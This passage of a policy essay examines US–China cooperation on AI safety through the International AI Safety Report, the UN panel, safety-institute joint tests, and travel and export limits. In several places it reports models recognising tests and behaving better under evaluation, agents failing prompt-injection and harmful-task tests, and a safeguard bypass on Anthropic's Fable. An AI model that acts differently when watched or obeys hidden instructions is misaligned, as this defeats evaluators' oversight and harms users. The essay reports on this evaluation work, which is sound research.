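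The February 2026 edition has 220 pages and 1,451 references (Fattahi, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). It focuses on frontier risks and no longer covers subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright. It reports that more models can tell a test from real use, so a dangerous capability might go unnoticed before release. An AI agent also placed in the top 5 per cent of teams in a major cybersecurity competition, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026).

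Fattahi notes that the experts agreed current AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, but their estimates of its likelihood ranged from implausible to likely within several years. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early may lock in useless measures and waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

### The missing American signature

The Biden administration nominated Khan for the interim edition, and he was still on the panel in January 2025. In a press release, the UK government then counted the United States and China among more than 30 countries that had mandated the Safety Report. According to the law firm Wiggin, Vice President JD Vance began his speech at the Paris summit in February by saying he was not there to talk about AI safety.

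The Trump administration nevertheless stayed on the panel for some time. The British list of July 2025 names Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce, as the American nominee. The October and November updates still referred to 30 countries, but the February 2026 edition lists 29, with the United States missing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) also gives 29 nations. The official description, "over 30 countries and international organisations", is correct only because it includes the UN, the EU and the OECD.

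Bengio said that American officials commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version. They may have objected to the content, but no specific objection is public, and the administration's general policy would have been reason enough. On 20 February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the AI summit in New Delhi that "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to Mint's *US totally rejects global AI governance*. He argued that a focus on safety and speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. The Safety Report does not propose global governance, so his argument is a poor one against its evidence, but it may explain why an official would not want his country's name on a document that came out of a safety summit.

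Individual Americans did not withdraw. The 2026 writers include researchers at Harvard, Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the draft, though OpenAI had not been a reviewer in 2025. A sceptical official in Washington could therefore question many of the people behind the Safety Report without dealing with a foreign institution. But the administration has given up a colleague in the Commerce Department who had read the drafts and had the job of explaining them.

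The clearest American use of the Safety Report is in California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which requires companies to report certain incidents. According to a Brookings summary of a private discussion in July 2026, the reporting provisions draw on the Safety Report and the state's own study. The discussion also covered efforts by New York and California to agree on what counts as an AI incident. Evidence from the report can therefore reach American law through state legislatures even while the White House rejects the process that produced it.

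Use of the Safety Report by Congress or federal agencies is harder to document. A week after publication, two of the writers presented the findings at a seminar at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, but almost any scientist can give such a seminar. Senator Bernie Sanders has appeared on a panel with Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. Zeng said there that nobody has a practical way to keep a superintelligent AI safe enough to avoid catastrophe. The panel is weak evidence of a link between the report and the federal government, because Sanders is only one senator and his interest depended on Zeng rather than on the report.

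Federal officials also need a summary of published research less than they did. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which companies can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to powerful models before release. Officials who can examine a model themselves may see little reason to wait for scientists to review the literature on older ones. But they cannot learn from this access what foreign officials believe about the same risks.

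### How Chinese officials treat it

China has kept its place on the panel. Its nominee in 2024 and 2025, Zeng Yi, was already well placed in China. SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025) lists him as a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and a board member of a national committee on AI governance. He also signed the first three statements of the scientists' dialogues. All four convenors of the dialogues work on the Safety Report, and three of them, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell, have been senior advisers to every edition.

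Few Chinese specialists help write the report. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, which publishes a newsletter on AI safety in China, has been a writer since the interim edition. None of the 2026 writers works at a Chinese university. The Chinese company Zhipu reviewed the 2025 edition, but no Chinese company is listed as a reviewer of the 2026 edition. The two countries thus take part in nearly opposite ways, since the Chinese government endorses the report and people at American institutions do much of the work on it.

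The British government commissioned the Safety Report, owns the copyright and provides part of the secretariat, which could hurt the report's credibility in Beijing. A Chinese official might see it as Western research that a few Chinese scientists have checked. Yao's and Zhang's roles are the best answer to that concern, because officials who respect them can ask them whether the writers listened.

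Chinese state media have reported favourably on the Safety Report. In *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, a *China Daily* article about the Washington seminar, Xu (2026) mentions that China was among the report's backers and that the report cites China's own framework for AI safety and voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. The article does not mention that the United States had dropped out, though it could easily have used this to criticise the United States.

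Xu also quotes a warning that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models more easily than from closed ones. This is the finding most likely to cause trouble in Beijing, because so many Chinese models are open-weight. In the November update, Bengio and colleagues had gone further, calling the methods for reducing the risks of such models immature. Some developers try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but researchers have reversed this by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples. After the warning, Xu describes how Chinese open models have narrowed the gap with the leaders, so a Chinese reader could take the passage as either a caution or a compliment.

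The strongest claim about Chinese policy comes from the Brookings discussion, where participants said that the Safety Report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law and are shaping the work of tracking risks. If so, scientists have put their vocabulary into a rival government's rules, which no statement from the scientists' dialogues has clearly done. But the speakers were anonymous under the meeting's rules, and the summary does not identify the law. Chinese officials could also have arrived at misuse and malfunction on their own, since both are ordinary ideas. The set of three is more distinctive than a phrase like "early warning", so comparing Chinese drafts from before and after May 2024 might show whether the categories came from the report.

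Some of the same participants thought Chinese officials would take evidence of catastrophic risk seriously only once they saw proof of artificial general intelligence, while others thought recent American models and policies were already changing officials' minds. If the first group is right, even a very good summary of today's research will not persuade Beijing to accept limits.

China is also preparing its own report. In March 2026 Zeng chaired a meeting where more than 50 experts discussed a draft framework for a report on understanding the risks of frontier AI and coordinating its governance, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), a body whose main event China hosts. The Chinese government may have reservations about a British-run process, since it would have less reason to support a second report if it were satisfied with the first. It may also want similar findings to reach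 Chinese officials from a source they trust more, which is at least plausible because Zeng is involved in both reports.

### The United Nations panel

The United Nations now also has a scientific body for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 for a three-year term, according to Newpages' *UN appoints AI scientific panel members, 2 Chinese scientists selected*. Its chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The United Nations' *Panel Members* shows that some members work for companies, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

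The panel's Chinese members are Song Haitao, who runs an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, a cloud computing specialist. Zeng is not on the panel, so China has two further experts with a role in an international assessment. *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists* (Li, 2026), published in *China Daily*, announced their candidacy and included praise for the panel from António Guterres, the UN secretary-general.

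American officials have been much cooler. Kratsios gave his New Delhi speech on the day Guterres announced that all the panel's members were in place. He accused the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the meeting of governments that the panel informs, of keeping up "a general atmosphere of fear". The United States still sent working-level officials to the Dialogue's first session in Geneva in July 2026.

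The panel presented its first report there. The report covered a much wider range of subjects than the Safety Report, including the economy, human rights and child safety. The panel found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. It estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. It also documented links between flattering chatbots and severe mental illness.

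Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies, arguing that recommendations would politicise the evidence. On 8 July, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues nevertheless published an essay arguing that the report had not established the panel's independence.

The UN panel has a better claim to represent the world than the Safety Report, because all 193 member states can take part in the dialogue it informs, whereas Britain chose the guests at the Bletchley summit that led to the report. Bengio and his colleagues narrowed the Safety Report to complement the panel. But the panel is unlikely to win over an American administration that distrusts the UN, and its breadth leaves less room for the risks that most worry frontier researchers. Bengio leads both efforts, which is efficient, but if officials in Washington or Beijing decided that he was an advocate rather than a neutral scientist,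 both assessments would lose credibility with them.

Beijing supports the UN but is also building alternatives to it. By July 2026, 29 countries had signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and expects to host in Shanghai. Participants in the Brookings discussion pointed out that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and they saw the organization as largely symbolic.

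### Public evidence and private talks

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams spent years on their glossary. The International AI Safety Report provides one too, along with findings that officials in either country can use without disclosing contact with foreigners. It also reaches people who would not be invited to a private dialogue, such as legislators in California.

Suppose an AI system causes an accident and American and Chinese officials meet a week later. An American proposes that each side test its own models and exchange results, and a colleague warns that some models behave better when they recognise a test. If the Chinese officials have never heard of this problem, the warning could sound like an excuse for inspecting Chinese laboratories. If both delegations have read the Safety Report, they can spend the first day designing a test the models do not recognise.

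Neither delegation can learn from the report what the other would accept. Its writers do not propose rules, so they cannot supply a ready proposal or make an offer that a government could later deny. They also rely mainly on published research, and a company's worst experience with an unreleased model may be known only inside the company. Private talks suit these problems better. Shanahan's group could argue over what records would convince a country that a killing was accidental, because nobody had to sign the result.

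Another disadvantage of signatures is that they make a government's withdrawal public. A government can lose interest in a private dialogue without anyone noticing, and its experts can keep talking until the next administration. When the United States withheld its name from the Safety Report, its absence was visible, and returning would look like a change of policy. But the scientists finished their work without American approval, whereas the private laboratory exchanges with China ended when the two governments turned against them.

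None of the Cold War scientists' channels issued anything comparable to the International AI Safety Report. Pugwash published short statements, and Doty's group published none. The nearest equivalent probably came from an official meeting in Geneva in 1958, where experts concluded that a system to monitor a test ban was feasible. The experts represented their governments, so their findings had more political weight than Bengio's report, and the negotiations that followed could start from them. But they had much less evidence, at least on underground explosions, and their agreement did not settle the dispute over inspections.

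The Geneva experts were also answering a question from their governments. Bengio's mandate is to describe what is known about a whole technology, which gives officials a lot of information but little to negotiate over. The governments could ask his writers a narrower question, such as whether outsiders can verify the results of a safety test without seeing the model itself. The existing rules would allow a technical answer, though Washington would probably have to nominate someone again before accepting it.

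## The network of AI safety institutes and China's absence from it

The International AI Safety Report summarises other people's tests, whereas AI safety institutes carry out their own. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes at the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023 so that their governments could evaluate advanced models themselves, TIME reported. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a network to connect these institutes with those that other countries were setting up.

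### Ten members and three joint tests

The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the founding document in Seoul, but the United States announced that Kenya would take the last place, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The network's mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes the members as technical organisations. They compare ways of testing models and do not negotiate limits on them.

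Some members had already run a pilot test by the time they met. American, British and Singaporean experts led the test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, a fact sheet from NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute. The test covered the model's general knowledge, its command of several languages and whether it invented facts when it should have relied on a supplied text. The experts found that small differences in method could affect the results.

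In February 2025 Singapore led a larger test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about subjects such as violent crime, privacy and attempts to trick a model past its safeguards (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The safeguards were slightly weaker in most other languages than in English. In Mandarin, Kiswahili and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

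The July 2025 test covered AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. In Singapore's part, an agent passed if it refused a malicious request, ignored a malicious instruction hidden in a file, or finished an innocent task without doing harm. One model passed about 46 per cent of the time on average and the other about 23 per cent, according to Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*.

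These figures partly measure competence, because an agent that failed a harmless task for technical reasons also failed the test. Canadian testers found that incompetence could also make an agent look safer. Models that began a harmful task in Farsi often finished only part of it, whereas they completed it in English. The testers attributed this to poor tool use and expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they improved.

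The institutes also used other models as judges. The judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the judge and the language. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both judges were stricter than the humans.

The United States did not take part in the agent test, but according to Australia's Department of Industry, American representatives attended the network directors' meeting that summer.

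### The word "safety" disappears

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* links to a sharper focus on national security. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a change MLex reported in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the network's coordinator, and the United States, its first chair, remained a member.

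The technical work has continued under the new names. The same ten members met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first joint guidance on how to evaluate models, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers topics such as choosing benchmarks, keeping logs and making sure a test draws out everything a model can do.

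The purpose of the American testing has changed more. President Trump's order of June 2026 set up a classified process, led by national security agencies in coordination with CAISI, for measuring models' cyber abilities. CAISI's name has since changed again and now refers to superintelligence, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. The administration has used "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" since an order in September (Tseng 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*).

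The British name change might barely show in Chinese, since *anquan* means both "safety" and "security." But officials in Beijing will have noticed that the American testers now help the National Security Agency (NSA) measure cyber weapons. They could more easily accept a foreign safety institute as a scientific partner than a body that does this work.

### Why China is outside

Sheehan gives the fullest account of how China came to be left out. In 2024, foreign experts told Chinese contacts that China would need its own safety institute to be considered for an invitation. Some Chinese specialists who cared about AI safety then pressed their government to create one. The bureaucracy debated the idea through the summer and autumn, and agencies competed to control the new body. They settled on an association of existing institutions, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA).

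The association was launched in Paris in February 2025, three months after the network's first meeting. Its documents there included early warning thresholds that resembled the scientists' proposals in Venice. Sheehan heard that the association, although not formally part of the government, answers to the National Development and Reform Commission.

China's lack of an institute can't be the whole explanation. The network accepts what its members call "government mandated offices", such as the European Union's AI Office, so its entry rules were fairly flexible. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a think-tank paper written before the first meeting, treated China's possible inclusion as an open question. All the members are allies or close partners of the United States, and the American administration, which was restricting China's access to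 chips, would have found it awkward to invite Chinese testers to San Francisco.

Joining the network may now be even harder for China, because in November 2026 six of the ten members signed an American-led pact to protect AI supply chains from "hostile actors". Tseng reports that the Chinese foreign ministry responded to the pact by objecting to "exclusive groupings", a criticism that could also apply to the network.

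### Who tests models in China

CnAISDA does not test models, though several of its members do, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. They include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry. In July 2025, the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. It requires tests for extreme risks before a model is released, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026).

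The Cyberspace Administration is responsible for the compulsory tests. Two bodies under it, the standards committee TC260 and the emergency response centre CNCERT, issued a framework of AI risks. The second version, from September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and a third version followed a year later. Sheehan adds that the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities, so security agencies are involved in both countries.

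Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing, also runs its own platform for monitoring the risks of frontier models. In August 2026 it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The work is published, so foreign testers can read and dispute it.

Asia Society finds that American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international meetings that both attended. In 2025 the Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy on the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations, and Asia Society thinks this would make the academy's participation in official talks awkward. CAISI assesses Chinese models, but Asia Society describes these assessments as sometimes politicised, which would make CAISI a difficult partner for the companies it has judged.

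The British and Singaporean institutes have some contact with Chinese testers through shared documents. The British institute helps run the International AI Safety Report, whose advisory panel has included Zeng Yi. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who help steer the Singapore Consensus, also backed the creation of CnAISDA, so Singapore's institute already has contact with two of the association's most senior supporters. But listing research topics together involves much less cooperation than running a test, and no Chinese body took part in the three joint tests.

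### Skill without authority

Institute staff work for governments, so they are closer to ministers than anyone in a Track II dialogue. CAISI has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI. But institute staff use this access to work with allies, while the scientists who meet Chinese colleagues in the dialogues have little access in Washington.

Working inside the government also exposes testers to politics. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while they carried out the new order. Lee and Hedlin put its budget at $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for the British institute, although American companies released 59 notable models in 2025 and British companies one.

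Asia Society describes the wider problem as an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. CAISI knows the most about testing frontier models, but it cannot license them or stop their release, and its agreements with companies are voluntary. The NSA has far more influence in Washington, but its job is to gather intelligence and defend networks, which takes different skills from testing how a model behaves. In China, the Shanghai laboratory can test a model but cannot decide what counts as a threat to national security. The Foreign Ministry can negotiate but cannot judge a test result. The Cyberspace Administration can require tests, but it built its system mainly to control political content.

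If this is right, the two countries' best testers could meet and develop a good method that neither government has to adopt. If powerful officials met instead, they could make a promise without anyone present knowing how to check it.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, is an exception because it has both the skill and the authority in its one field. Since April 2024 it has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Asia Society suggests that nuclear and biological risks might therefore be an easier subject for early technical talks than cyberattacks, in which each country suspects the other.

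The gap may also be narrower in China than on a chart of ministries. Velikhov had no formal power over Soviet nuclear testing, but he could speak to Gorbachev. Xue Lan has lectured to the Politburo, and a test result that he or Yao vouched for might reach the leadership without passing through a ministry. As far as outsiders know, CAISI's head has no such standing with Trump, so the gap could be a more serious obstacle in Washington than in Beijing.

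### What a joint test with China could show

The stations of 1986 showed that Soviet officials would accept foreign instruments, and they let seismologists correct for the rock under Kazakhstan. A joint AI test could allow a similar correction. Suppose American and Chinese testers give the same agent 156 tasks, the number in each language of the 2025 test, and careful human reviewers would pass it on 62 of them, or 40 per cent. The Americans use an automated judge that is too lenient in English and passes 20 more, which raises the score to 53 per cent. The same judge is too strict in Mandarin and wrongly fails 10, so the Chinese score is 33 per cent. If the two governments had agreed that an agent must pass half the tasks, they would accuse each other of cheating. Running the test together would show them that the judge had caused the gap.

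But AI models are harder to measure than rock. Some agents in the 2025 test identified the setting as artificial, and one that had agreed to invent false personal data advised using "such simulations responsibly". Developers also replace models within months, so the two countries would have to repeat the work often.

The other benefit, evidence that a rival will grant access, is harder to get from open-weight models. CAISI can test a Chinese one without asking permission, just as instruments in Norway could record Soviet explosions. The equivalent of a monitoring station in Kazakhstan would be Chinese access to an unreleased American model, or American access to an unreleased Chinese one. Chinese researchers have argued that a serious safety assessment requires access to the system, but Asia Society says Washington can easily interpret this as an attempt to obtain sensitive technology.

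A joint test could also give away secrets unrelated to the model's design. A set of questions about making a pathogen is dangerous in itself, and a company that has seen the questions can train its model to pass the test. The American order keeps its cyber benchmark classified partly because the threshold would reveal what the government can do in attack and defence. A tester's best methods for getting past safeguards would help anyone trying to misuse the model. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute recommends "selective disclosure" even in published work, explaining the purpose and method of a test while withholding the sensitive data.

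These secrets would rule out joint tests of the most dangerous abilities for now, but the testing methods are much less sensitive. In the cyber part of the 2025 test, for example, doubling the amount of text an agent could process before it had to stop produced almost no extra successes. A Chinese laboratory could use that finding without learning how to attack anything. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that he expected the two governments to exchange practices for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

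Singapore and South Korea's AI safety institutes have run a joint test whose design would also suit two rivals. For *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), they agreed on the agent's main features and the criteria for judging it, then each built its own test environment to see whether that affected the findings. The agents did 12 routine jobs, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival. An American and a Chinese laboratory could do the same with one open-weight model from each country, without having to reveal secrets to each other.

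In a joint test with China, each side would need to run its own half. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined the roles of all ten members in the network's joint tests and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent test, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues cannot tell whether Kenya chose this arrangement. A Chinese laboratory that only translated and marked answers would struggle to explain to a sceptical official in Beijing how it knew the result was right.

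## Limits on contact between researchers, then and now

A Chinese laboratory would struggle to run half of a joint test if its staff could not travel abroad, and could not run it at all if they could not use the model. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments restricted both travel and access to models. Cold War governments also restricted scientists, but they started with almost no contact and allowed more a few visits at a time. Washington and Beijing are now trying to reduce contact that has grown for decades.

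### Travel by permission

By 1938 Soviet scientists had lost nearly every link with foreign colleagues, including private letters. The main link left was the exchange of published journals. During the Cold War Soviet scientists needed official approval for each trip abroad. Exit commissions checked whether applicants were politically reliable, and delegations often included someone who reported on the others, as Pavlichenko did at Pugwash.

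The United States had its own restrictions on travel. Senator Pat McCarran sponsored two laws, in 1950 and 1952, that kept out foreigners with communist connections, and consuls used them to refuse or delay visas for European scientists. The State Department also refused passports to Americans whose politics it distrusted. In 1952 it stopped the chemist Linus Pauling from attending a scientific meeting in London. The Supreme Court curbed this practice in 1958 by ruling that Congress had not authorised the secretary of state to refuse passports because of a citizen's beliefs.

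### Exchange by quota

In January 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first general agreement on exchanges. According to an essay from the Russian International Affairs Council, the two governments regulated the visits in detail. They named the bodies that would organise the visits, which could last from two weeks to a year. They set the size of a group of medical scientists at three or four people and listed the Soviet cities that visitors could see. They also paired Moscow State University with Columbia and Leningrad State University with Harvard, and set the number of professors and students who could go in each of the next two academic years.

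Soviet negotiators asked for a clause letting the Soviet and American academies of sciences arrange their own programme, according to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004). The academies agreed on one in 1959, mainly for visits by leading scientists. Shields, in *Cold War Scientific Diplomacy and Identity*, also lists guest lectures and joint symposia, and finds that the scientists came to see themselves as ambassadors.

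In the winter of 1957–58, the committee that represented American universities expected the large ones to make their own arrangements with Soviet universities, while it would only pass on information and help small colleges, according to the history *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*. Instead, the State Department renegotiated the terms about every two years, at first with a Soviet committee for cultural relations and later with the Foreign Ministry. One early proposal was to exchange 100 junior scholars a year, but nobody had asked the universities whether they could manage it.

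American exchanges with Eastern European academies in the 1960s and 1970s had quotas in person-months. A quota of 60 person-months would cover 60 visits of one month or five visits of one year, so the organisers had to choose between introducing many people and letting a few work together properly. Qualified applicants usually asked for more months than the quota allowed, according to the National Academies' *Interacademy Programs Between the United States and Eastern Europe 1967-2009*.

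The number of people exchanged with the Soviet Union tended to follow political events by about two years. Détente began in 1969, but 1971 was the second-lowest year for American participants, and their number rose substantially only in 1973. *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* concludes from this that the exchanges reflected relations between the governments and did little to change them. The exchanges never stopped completely before the Soviet Union dissolved. The quotas may have helped, because they committed each government to a number of visits as well as limiting them, so cancelling the visits would have broken an agreement.

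### The dispute over open research

The quotas applied to official exchanges, but people in Moscow could still read American journals. In the early 1980s, Reagan administration officials argued that the Soviet Union was using openly published American science to build weapons, and they pressed conference organisers to withdraw papers. The National Academy of Sciences asked a panel led by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, to examine the issue.

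The Corson panel reported in 1982 that the Soviet Union was acquiring a good deal of Western technology, but that very little of it came through universities and open scientific communication. It recommended leaving most research unrestricted and controlling only narrow areas with direct military uses. In September 1985 Reagan signed NSDD-189, a directive that largely followed this advice. The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Such research was to stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government was to classify any results it needed to keep secret.

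That rule is harder to apply to frontier AI. If a Chinese doctoral student and an American professor publish a method for detecting when a model is hiding its abilities, their paper is plainly fundamental research. But if an engineer at an American company finds the same method while working on an unreleased model, and the company keeps it private, the method is neither published nor classified. Much of the most advanced knowledge about AI is in this position.

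### American limits on Chinese students and researchers

In 2018 the first Trump administration launched the China Initiative, a programme that investigated scientists with links to China. Prosecutors charged more than two dozen academics, according to TIME. The Biden administration ended the programme in February 2022, after critics complained that it treated researchers of Chinese origin as suspects.

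A presidential proclamation of 29 May 2020 bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to universities that the American government links to China's military. By 8 September 2020 the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation, The Express Tribune reported. A spokeswoman called the people affected "a small subset" of Chinese students and scholars. She also described the measure as part of the American response to China's restrictions on democracy in Hong Kong, although the rule concerns military research. Biden left the proclamation in force. Binghamton University tells its foreign students that the State Department has not clearly defined the categories the proclamation covers, though undergraduates are exempt.

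In 2025 the department announced that it would look more closely at Chinese students in certain fields, but declined to give examples of those fields. A spokesperson said the United States "will not tolerate the CCP's [Chinese Communist Party's] exploitation of U.S. universities", according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2025). Students choosing a subject and professors choosing students therefore had to guess which fields the government considered sensitive.

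The 2026 measures mostly apply to students of every nationality. Students can currently stay for as long as their studies last. In July the administration issued a rule that would limit their stay to four years at a time, though many doctorates take longer. A federal judge suspended the rule on 14 September, before it took effect, according to the University at Buffalo's *Fixed Admission Rule Temporary Pause*, and the case continues. In October the Department of Homeland Security proposed charging universities $70,000 for each foreign graduate who applies to work in the United States after a degree, and another $30,000 for an extension, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). Universities have said they cannot afford this, but the administration has usually enacted its rules on higher education with few changes, according to Higher Ed Dive's *International student enrollment fell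 2.7% in 2025-26*.

Funding also affects contact at an earlier stage. AAU, an association of American research universities, says that cuts to federal research funding have helped reduce foreign students' interest in coming to the United States. Cuts can also keep researchers out without any visa refusals, if the laboratories that would have employed them lose their grants.

The United States still had 254,458 Chinese students in the 2025–26 academic year, including 114,043 at graduate level (Childs, 2026, *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year*). That is almost a third below the peak of about 373,000 in 2019–20. The fall probably reflects the pandemic and the growth of Chinese universities as well as the visa rules.

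As in the 1970s, the totals may lag behind political changes. The number of doctoral students from all countries rose by 3 per cent in 2025–26, but many of them had enrolled years earlier. The number of foreign students in their first year at an American university fell by 18 per cent, and a preliminary survey of more than 800 institutions in autumn 2026 found a further drop of 15 per cent. Nearly nine in ten of those institutions said the visa process had hurt enrolment.

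### The order to Anthropic

American export controls on AI had covered chips and the tools for making them, as LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* notes. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department extended them to particular models, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a legal analysis, calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

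The order could apply within the United States because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". If a Chinese engineer in San Francisco opened one of the models, that would count as an export to China.

Anthropic responded by switching both models off for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said officials seemed worried about a way around Fable's safeguards that someone had used to find a few minor software flaws. It argued that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing the problem down, but the government did not publish its evidence.

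The order treated foreign nationals from allied countries the same as those from rivals such as China. It covered the British staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release. Foreign safety researchers at Anthropic lost access to the models that most needed study.

The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's advanced AI models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his department could bring the controls back. Officials had also considered a more lasting limit, a ban on foreigners working on such models, in early discussions of Trump's June order on AI,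 according to a source cited in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026), though the idea never reached a draft.

### China's control over departures

The Chinese government has been making it harder for its leading AI specialists to go abroad. In March 2025 officials reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* lists the officials' concerns as data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff. Some engineers at private companies already had to report their travel plans.

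By May 2026, some people at private Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to travel abroad, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Beijing had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies, and some of their employers keep their passports. Officials now choose people at private firms based on how important they consider each person's work, regardless of rank.

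In September the government extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), which also relies on unnamed sources. Nobody outside the government seems to know how many people are on the list.

Some of the rules are public. Since 15 September 2026, Chinese authorities have been able to stop people from leaving the country if they are thought to endanger "industrial or technological security" or have broken the rules on importing and exporting technology. Someone who breaks the law abroad can lose the right to travel for six months to three years after returning. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that these terms are vague and outsiders will learn how officials interpret them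 only from actual cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

The limits have not stopped the scientists' dialogues. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin both attended the London meeting in April 2026. Company leaders are more exposed, because the new rules seem to be aimed at people like the Zhipu and ByteDance executives who signed the Beijing red lines, though no report says that either man is on the list. Organisers can avoid the problem by meeting in China, but then American participants have to travel. Executives who need permission to attend an AI safety meeting may also be more careful about what they say there.

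The restrictions could backfire on Beijing. Bloomberg's report suggests that ambitious engineers may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay in China or move abroad, before they become important enough to need permission.

### How much contact there is

If the two governments had carried out the proposal of the late 1950s, they would have exchanged 100 junior scholars a year. In 2025–26, American universities had more than 100,000 Chinese graduate students. The comparison is rough, since the larger figure counts everyone enrolled that year in every subject, and almost none work on AI safety.

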